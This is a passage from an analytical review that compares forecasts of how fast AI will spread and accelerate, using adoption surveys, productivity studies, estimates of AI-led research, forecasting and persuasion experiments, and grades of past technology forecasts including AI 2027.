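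Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive, whereas anyone can use a chatbot for free, and that someone who bought a PC probably used it for more hours. They say generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC when measured by intensity of use. The survey has no hours for PC users in 1984, but it shows that most people used AI lightly in 2024. Only 9 percent of workers used it every workday, according to the February 2025 estimate. On days when workers used it, about a third used it for an hour or more and a fifth for less than 15 minutes. Bick and colleagues estimate that people used generative AI in 1 to 5 percent of all work hours.

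Generative AI reached even this low figure in two years, while electric motors took about 16 years to reach a broadly similar share of machine power in factories. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, since a motor turns the whole loom while a chatbot may improve one paragraph of a report. It is also too early to know whether AI will go from 5 percent to half faster than electrification did.

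Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some popular evidence of rapid adoption is poor. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix or Facebook. Their guide says the chart reflects people trying something new out of curiosity, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. But the slowdown did not last, and ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

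Another of their examples shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. When GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. People had been slow to change their habits, and the new product meant they no longer had to. But developers can't remove a hospital's liability for mistakes by changing a product.

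### Why workers and firms give different answers

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares a survey of individuals with the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. In November 2025, about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. At the end of that year, about 18 percent of firms said they used AI.

The Census Bureau changed its method for surveying firms in late 2025, so the figures on their AI use effectively come from two different surveys. Under the old method, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September. Under the new one, it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), which is equivalent to about 35 percent a year. Adoption may have slowed, or the new question may pick up a different group of firms, so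 the two series can't be reliably combined into one trend.

Part of the gap between adoption rates for workers and for firms arises because each firm counts once, however many people it employs. If one company with 91 employees uses AI and nine sole traders do not, 10 percent of firms use it, but 91 percent of workers are in a firm that does. Workers also use tools that their employers have never officially adopted. Bick, Blandin and Deming quote the founder of Box, an online storage company, who remembers employees in the early 2010s signing up through a web browser and bringing the service into their companies without the IT department.

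Workers can also try a chatbot at once, while firms take longer to reorganise. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares Europe with the United States and finds that more workers use AI where firms actively encourage it, and that adoption is also linked to how firms manage their personnel. Encouragement may partly be a result of use, since firms whose staff already like AI have more reason to encourage it.

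Between August 2025 and May 2026, researchers showed nearly 14,000 American workers a list of the main tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth summarises the result as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have AI use above 50 percent among the people who do them, and none has use above 70 percent.

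Some occupations use AI much more or much less than the content of their work would predict. Only 17 percent of medical secretaries use it, against a predicted 61 percent, and the researchers note that such occupations handle sensitive records. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted share. The low use among medical secretaries supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that privacy rules and the consequences of errors slow adoption even where AI could do the work. The high use among laundry workers shows people finding uses that nobody planned for them, as one would expect with an unusually general tool. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, so use per worker will probably grow for a while even if AI stops improving.

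Among doctors, too, using AI is more common than relying on it. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, counting software that transcribes dictated notes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that about 12 percent used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

### More code, but few more downloads

People who used generative AI for work in 2024 said it saved them 5.4 percent of their work hours on average. Since about 26 percent of workers were users, that comes to 1.4 percent of all work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that these savings could raise productivity across the economy by 1.1 percent. They rely on workers' own guesses about how long a task would otherwise have taken, and assume that workers use the saved time productively.

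Studies that measure results find larger gains in activity than in output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what the software should do, test it and find users who want it. Still, a 30 percent rise in releases is large by the standards of most technologies, and downloads are an imperfect measure of value because companies write a lot of software for their own use.

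Large companies report something similar. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These figures are self-reported, and managers may find it hard to separate AI's effect on profit from other influences that year.

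This evidence is consistent with the early years of electrification, but also with a technology that will disappoint. *AI 2027* also predicted gradual diffusion at this stage. The adoption data count against the simpler claims that AI is spreading no faster than the PC did and that its rapid spread among individuals has already transformed firms.

### When AI leads AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a research feedback loop would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong, so measurements inside AI companies matter more to the dispute than those from ordinary offices. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

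Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used its own models to rate the work. If the ratings of who led each project are wrong, the index will be wrong too. Anthropic also sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to be explained by a small rating error, but outsiders would need the underlying records to confirm it.

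Even if the index is accurate, the pace of research need not have doubled. Suppose AI removes a quarter of the time a research project takes, and people do the rest at the same speed as before. The project then takes three quarters as long, so research goes only a third faster. The table gives the greatest possible speed-up for other shares.

| Share of research time AI removes | Greatest possible speed-up |
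|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

People still have to supervise and check the 26 percent of the work that AI leads, so the time saved could be less than 26 percent. Researchers may also have to wait for computers, however quickly AI writes the code. But the speed-up from AI could be larger, since AI might run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

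The absence of a doubling therefore fits both views. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up the fictional company's work on algorithms by 50 percent in early 2026, also well short of a doubling. In the table, most of the acceleration comes near the end. Going from no automation to 50 percent doubles the pace, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. If *AI 2027* is right, measurements could look unremarkable until only a few human bottlenecks remained, and governments would then have little time to respond.

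One reader of the Asterisk statement asked what would happen if AI automated 60 to 70 percent of research tasks but people remained essential for new ideas. If those tasks take up the same share of research time, research would go at most 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast. That would be a remarkable change for AI companies, but research would not speed up further without more automation. The dispute is largely about whether the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate.

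Independent measurements show the speed of progress more clearly than its cause. METR's time horizons for coding tasks began doubling faster after 2024, well before February 2026, when Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research. AI may have helped researchers in smaller ways before then, but AI-led research can't explain most of that acceleration. New training methods and increased spending on computers are more likely causes.

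Company demonstrations also need outside checks. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody else could check whether the agents had copied existing software. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This concession is notable because they are critics of AI hype, but a feedback loop would require more than the ability to program for long periods.

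### Whether AI can out-forecast trained people

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that, however quickly people adopt AI, it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think some tasks, including this one, involve so much unavoidable uncertainty that skilled people already perform close to the limit.

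Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and no available information could improve that estimate. A forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 percent will score 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor call the 0.21 irreducible error, so the second forecaster could improve by only 0.01.

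An article in Lawfare gives a reason to expect a high irreducible error in political forecasts. Carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, but governments react to one another's moves and so change what the forecaster was trying to predict. This shows that no forecaster can be perfect, but not that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit, which is the claim that matters here.

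The AI Futures Project replies that human evolution did not select for the best possible Brier score, so it would be a coincidence if people had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that human ability also comes from training, data and tools, including AI. They think forecasting is unlike chess because enormous amounts of fast calculation add little accuracy. But if the human team may use ever better AI, no AI will ever beat it by much, so their prediction is testable only while the tools stay simple.

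An article from the Harvard Kennedy School explains that superforecasters are the usual standard of human performance in forecasting. The ForecastBench project compares AI systems with them. In July 2023, AI forecast slightly worse than ordinary people and far worse than superforecasters. Gardner says in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that this is no longer true. He co-wrote a book on superforecasters, so he has little reason to belittle them.

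*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction is that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, so matching them would not falsify it. The results would also have to come from geopolitical questions, since an AI system might win a mixed contest by being good at predicting share prices. Small differences also take a long time to establish. In the example above, the forecasters would need to answer more than 300 independent questions of that kind before the better one's lead could be clearly distinguished from luck, and there are not that many important elections in a year.

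More revealing evidence will come after AI reaches the level of the best human teams. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, AI's improvement should level off there. Continued improvement at much the same rate would mean that those teams were never near the limit.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar prediction about persuasion, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. When they wrote the essay, they had already looked at experiments in which AI persuaded people to believe a claim or to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They did not think these tests revealed much, because believing a claim required no sacrifice and people often give to charity willingly.

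Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with trained human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

It is less clear whether donating is against someone's self-interest. A donor is poorer afterwards, but may be glad to have given. Narayanan and Kapoor had set charity aside before the experiment took place, so they could say it did not meet their terms without changing those terms after the fact. In an experiment that did meet them, people would have to be persuaded to do something they would regret, such as handing over a password or making a bad investment, and researchers could run it only with harmless substitutes.

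The result still weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor gave persuasion as an example of a task on which people are already near the limit of what is possible. If AI can raise nearly three times as much as professionals, people were not near the limit for donations, and there is less reason to assume they are near it for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor might attribute some of the gap to patience, since they say they are unsure how much to allow for such minor human limitations. But an AI system's patience would be as useful to a fraudster as its eloquence.

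### Results that would separate the two views

Adoption data could refute the slow forecast even without strong AGI. If hospitals, courts and banks let AI make important decisions within a year or two of it becoming able to, the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would turn out to be weak. Slow adoption by such institutions cannot refute *AI 2027* in the same way, because the adopters that matter most in its forecast are the AI companies themselves.

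Strong evidence for the feedback loop would be a sustained doubling or more in the pace of AI research that extra staff and computers could not explain, confirmed by someone outside the company. What the absence of a doubling would mean depends on how much of the work AI is doing. If AI is doing 26 percent, it would be little evidence either way. If AI led 95 percent of the research and the pace had still barely changed, *AI 2027* would need an explanation for what was holding it back.

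Results in forecasting and persuasion can show only whether people are already near the limit in those two tasks. An AI system that beat every team of superforecasters would still need a regulator's approval to prescribe drugs, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about diffusion even if they are wrong about human limits. Being wrong about human limits would do more harm to their case for keeping AI under control, because they say control is much easier if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern.

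Narayanan and Kapoor want better measurements of the present before more predictions. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. Reaching that level would not prove that the field was about to change, but researchers could then measure how long hospitals or law firms took to use an ability that AI had been shown to have.

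## How past forecasts of technology and AI have turned out

AI has been in wide use for only a few years, but some earlier forecasts of technology are now old enough to check. The most famous set is in *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, in which Herman Kahn, the pioneer of scenarios, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

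Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate every forecast on the list from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Hines, who teaches forecasting methods at the University of Houston, later graded the list himself and found that 49 of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25 had come close.

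Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these forecasts. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, partly because the same book has a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83 percent likely. If so, they were far too confident. Muehlhauser concedes that they may have meant something weaker, and they deny in the book that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

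About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no more than half were correct in any of the other eight fields. Albright wonders whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. The economist John Kay points out in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs from 1966 onwards would have expected far more than happened. Only in electronics would they have expected too little. Another possible explanation, then, is that Kahn and Wiener were about equally optimistic in every field and turned out to be right in the one where progress kept up. AI forecasters who extend trends in computing have one good precedent, but people in 1966 could have said much the same about aircraft.

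In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) graded predictions made by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Technical experts did little better than anyone else, and expertise in the particular field did not help.

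### A bigger dynamite and a better fax machine

The forecast about nuclear explosives makes sense if one thinks of them as very powerful dynamite. The American government tested the idea for years, and in 1962 a single underground explosion in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth. Nuclear explosives could dig as the comparison suggested, but unlike dynamite, they left the site radioactive. The government gave up the programme in the 1970s, largely because of contamination and public opposition.

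Paul Krugman made the opposite mistake in 1998, when he predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Both can send a document in seconds, but a fax machine does little else, while people kept inventing new uses for the internet. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that manufacturers adopted the internet much faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected. Krugman's forecast looks less wrong if judged only on productivity, since the boom from information technology was already fading by 2005.

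In each case the similarity was real, but the forecaster overlooked a more important difference. The errors also went in opposite directions, so forecasters can't correct for them by always expecting less. As an example of excessive optimism in the same industry, Youtie and colleagues cite the technologies for integrating factory systems that forecasters promoted in the 1980s. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that such forecasts are usually too optimistic, but lists computers and wireless telephony as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors.

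### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that he could learn little from past exercises. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Even an exact forecast may be impossible to check. A 1980 forecast predicted how many cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers later found two sources, but both had figures only for other years, so they had to guess.

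Some forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong. In one from 1967, installed power in the European Economic Community was expected to grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The forecast must have been about nuclear power, because the 1970 figure is too small to be total capacity. The whole world had only about 370,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000.

Muehlhauser also argues that grades for past forecasts would be hard to interpret. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90. Graders seldom have a baseline, such as a poll from the time or a simple extension of the trend, so they can't tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. Few forecasters expected anyone to check, so they had little reason to be careful. And because hardly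 anyone ran controlled experiments, graders can't tell which method produced a good record.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political experts, but the studies provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined with time, but by less than he had assumed, although people often cite the results as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. In Tetlock's later project, which identified the first superforecasters, most questions covered the next one to six months. Skill on such questions may not carry over to predicting the year in which AGI arrives.

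### Predicted dates for human-level AI

AI researchers have a reputation for promising too much. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In a 2016 study, Muehlhauser concluded that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how widespread it was even then. After 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might arrive soon. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

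Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 paper. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the year. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like ones that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date merely because an expert gave it. It is weaker evidence about when AI will arrive, since people who always predict it within about twenty years will eventually be right.

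### How forecasters did on AI tests

Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

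| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should raise their trust in the experts to 79 percent based on the Olympiad result alone (8.6 divided by the sum of 8.6 and 2.3). Treating all four results as independent would raise it above 98 percent. But one unexpected improvement in language models could explain all four, so they provide much less evidence than four independent results would.

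Another reason for caution is that the experts' better results on AI may owe something to a general optimism about technology. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on climate technology as well as on AI, and on climate this made them less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

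Individual forecasters from both groups clearly beat members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasts that extend trends in AI, at least for the next two or three years.

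Tournament participants who were accurate on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so the results do not show whom to believe about catastrophe. More of the AI questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent.

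When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. This revision does not show that their earlier forecasts were wrong.

### Too high on tests, too low on revenue

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to reach 88 percent by the end of the year. It reached 81 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The same forecasters expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half what it was. One participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, made both mistakes and notes that they are the reverse of the usual view, in which AI does well on tests and disappoints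 in practice. The same writer's mid-January forecast of the time horizon for software tasks in 2026, however, already seemed clearly too low by early March, as *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises that forecasters as a group should not change their views much just because they overestimated test scores. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late because they think test scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores mean little, and a disappointing score is evidence only for the first view.

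The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48 percent. That is close to the rate for Kahn and Wiener's list, but the similarity means little because both groups of forecasters could choose how daring to be.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2021

Most of these forecasts were separate claims, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* described five years of AI development as a connected story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", and then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China and AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, but the story placed these events in mid-2024 and 2025, respectively. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did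 not happen.

This fits Wise's finding that people predict technologies better than their effects. Kokotajlo could extend trends in computing and model size, but to predict propaganda he also had to guess what political campaigns would do with AI and how voters would respond.

The verdict comes from Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, so it is not independent. Selection is also a problem. If twenty people had published such stories in 2021, each with a 5 percent chance of looking prescient by luck, the chance that at least one would look prescient would be 64 percent, and readers would remember only the successes. Kokotajlo's story contained many specific claims, so pure luck is a poor explanation, but nobody has collected and graded the other AI stories of that year.

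### How to calculate a pace score

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* by estimating how fast real events were moving compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion on the private market when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later, but OpenAI reached that value in October, six months later, so its value grew at about a third of the scenario's pace.

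| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and they considered most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. For example, as predicted, AI agents for everyday errands struggled to find users, while agents for programming spread quickly.

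The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging within categories and then across them gives 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 to 84 percent. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and the authors are less sure about what a given amount of it will achieve than about how much companies will have, so they rejected direct averaging.

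Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the amount of computing it might need. Alexander's later assessment, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but far off on algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would let researchers do 30 percent more with the same computers each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, her rate compounds to a gain of less than 4 times, compared with 243 times at the actual rate. Averaging the grades for her inputs would therefore have given a good mark to a forecast that was far too slow.

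### What the authors could choose

The authors graded their own predictions. They published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can check the arithmetic, but several of the grades also depend on judgement. The clearest example is the time horizon for coding. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. The first figure is a fair test of the model, but the second compares progress with the curve that readers saw in April 2025.

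Graders can differ even on a test score. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by a different grader, credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, while the forecasters themselves credit the same model with 74.5 percent. The higher figure probably allows the model several attempts. The other grader also calls a score of 82 percent in late September "remarkably close", though it was three points low and one month late. But the forecast was made only about five months before its deadline, so a one-month delay means that progress ran at roughly 80 percent of the predicted pace.

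The worst score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, and it is arguably too harsh. The authors overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the story. A METR experiment later found that programmers in early 2025 took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. For example, the authors might have thought that AI made research 1.2 times as fast and would soon make it 1.4 times as fast. If the true figure started at 1.0 and has since risen to 1.2, AI has improved by as much as they expected, but the grade shows no progress because 1.2 was their starting estimate. The AI Futures Project says that something like this happened.

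In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the update dropped some old predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, on which the story had done badly. The authors' largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they chose to measure this showed no change, and they now wonder whether they should have picked another. In the story, China also merges its AI projects under state direction, which they concede has not happened. Both errors concern how people would react to AI, as did Kokotajlo's error about propaganda.

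### From a pace to a date

The assessment also uses the score to adjust the original forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that AI will stay behind schedule by the same proportion, although the story's main claim is that progress will speed up once AI does the research.

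The first substantial outside test of that claim came in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their own forecasts back to 2027.

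This estimate is the best evidence so far for a research feedback loop, and it is stronger than Anthropic's own figures because METR is a separate organisation. It is still uncertain and covers only one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so each assessment could be right about a different company.

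According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, also by Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4 percent chance. That forecast was not necessarily a mistake, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 25 events a 4 percent chance each should expect one of them to happen. Telling bad judgement from bad luck would take many forecasts at similar odds, and Kokotajlo has not made many that have resolved.

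### Predictions that have not come due

The most important claims in these stories are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also described one path to superintelligence. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists the essay's predictions of AGI by 2027 and a formal government AGI project as unresolved, and an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as too early to grade. It finds that AI revenue is behind schedule, at no more than about $60 billion a year in March 2026 compared with the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion.

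When the deadlines pass, AGI's arrival would be stronger evidence about which forecasters to trust than its absence. Suppose a reader equally trusts two forecasters, one who gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another who gives it 5 percent. If AGI arrives by then, the reader should put 89 percent of their trust in the first forecaster. If it does not, the first forecaster's share should fall only from 50 to 39 percent, because that forecaster also thought AGI would probably take longer.

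## What experiments show about analogies, stories and scenarios

Experimenters can test whether analogies or scenarios help forecasters by giving the same problem to people who use them and people who do not, then comparing the answers. Psychologists and management researchers have run such experiments for decades, usually on problems unrelated to AI.

### Recalling several past cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped design a new course for Israeli high schools. He asked each member of the team how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member who had worked on many such courses how similar projects had gone. The man recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The team's most useful evidence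 was this member's knowledge of earlier projects, which he apparently had not used until Kahneman asked about them.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Green and Armstrong tested whether asking experts for similar cases improves their predictions. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and discarded the answers of anyone who recognised the case. In one conflict, a telecoms company made a hostile takeover bid, and in another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The experts were given three to six possible outcomes to choose from for each conflict.

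Some experts simply made a prediction. Others described as many similar past conflicts as they could and listed the similarities and differences. They then rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10 and said which of the possible outcomes it had ended in. The researchers used the outcome of the most similar conflict as that expert's forecast. The table gives the results from the 2004 working paper of the same title.

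| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Expert thought of one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The improvement varied widely. For the dam dispute, accuracy rose from 50 to 92 percent, but for a nurses' pay dispute, unaided experts did better than those who used analogies. Only one of the 12 experts who used analogies for the takeover bid predicted the outcome correctly.

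Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Listing analogies took more work, so fewer experts replied to that request, and those who did may have been more motivated. Some experts who were asked for analogies could not think of any, and the researchers counted their 44 forecasts as unaided. Moving those forecasts back to the analogies group lowers its accuracy from 46 to about 42 percent, which is still better than unaided judgement.

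The benefit of thinking of several analogies is less certain, because the experts who did so may have understood the conflict better. Long experience probably does not explain their better results, since experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

Green and Armstrong's results give little support to averaging many reference classes. When they pooled all 210 analogies, four ways of combining them were only 39 or 40 percent accurate. Using each expert's closest analogy was more accurate than pooling, and also more accurate than letting the experts make the final prediction themselves, which gave 42 percent. In the 22 cases where experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right a quarter of the time, while using the closest analogy would have been right 45 percent of the time.

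Green and Armstrong found only two earlier experiments to compare with theirs. In one, 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks and explained how these related to the assignment were twice as likely to finish on time. In the other, researchers used past sales promotions to forecast new ones and did no better than an experienced buyer.

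### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Their average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

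The two averages cannot both be right. If the superpowers suspend relations in 14 of 10,000 possible versions of 1983, an invasion of Poland can accompany the suspension in at most 14 of them, not 47. Adding an event to a forecast can never increase the number of possible futures in which the forecast comes true.

However, no individual forecaster gave both answers. Reading about Poland may have reminded the second group of a way relations could collapse that the first group had not considered. If so, the higher estimate was reasonable and the first group's was too low. A detailed story about AI could similarly help readers by showing them how an outcome they had dismissed might happen.

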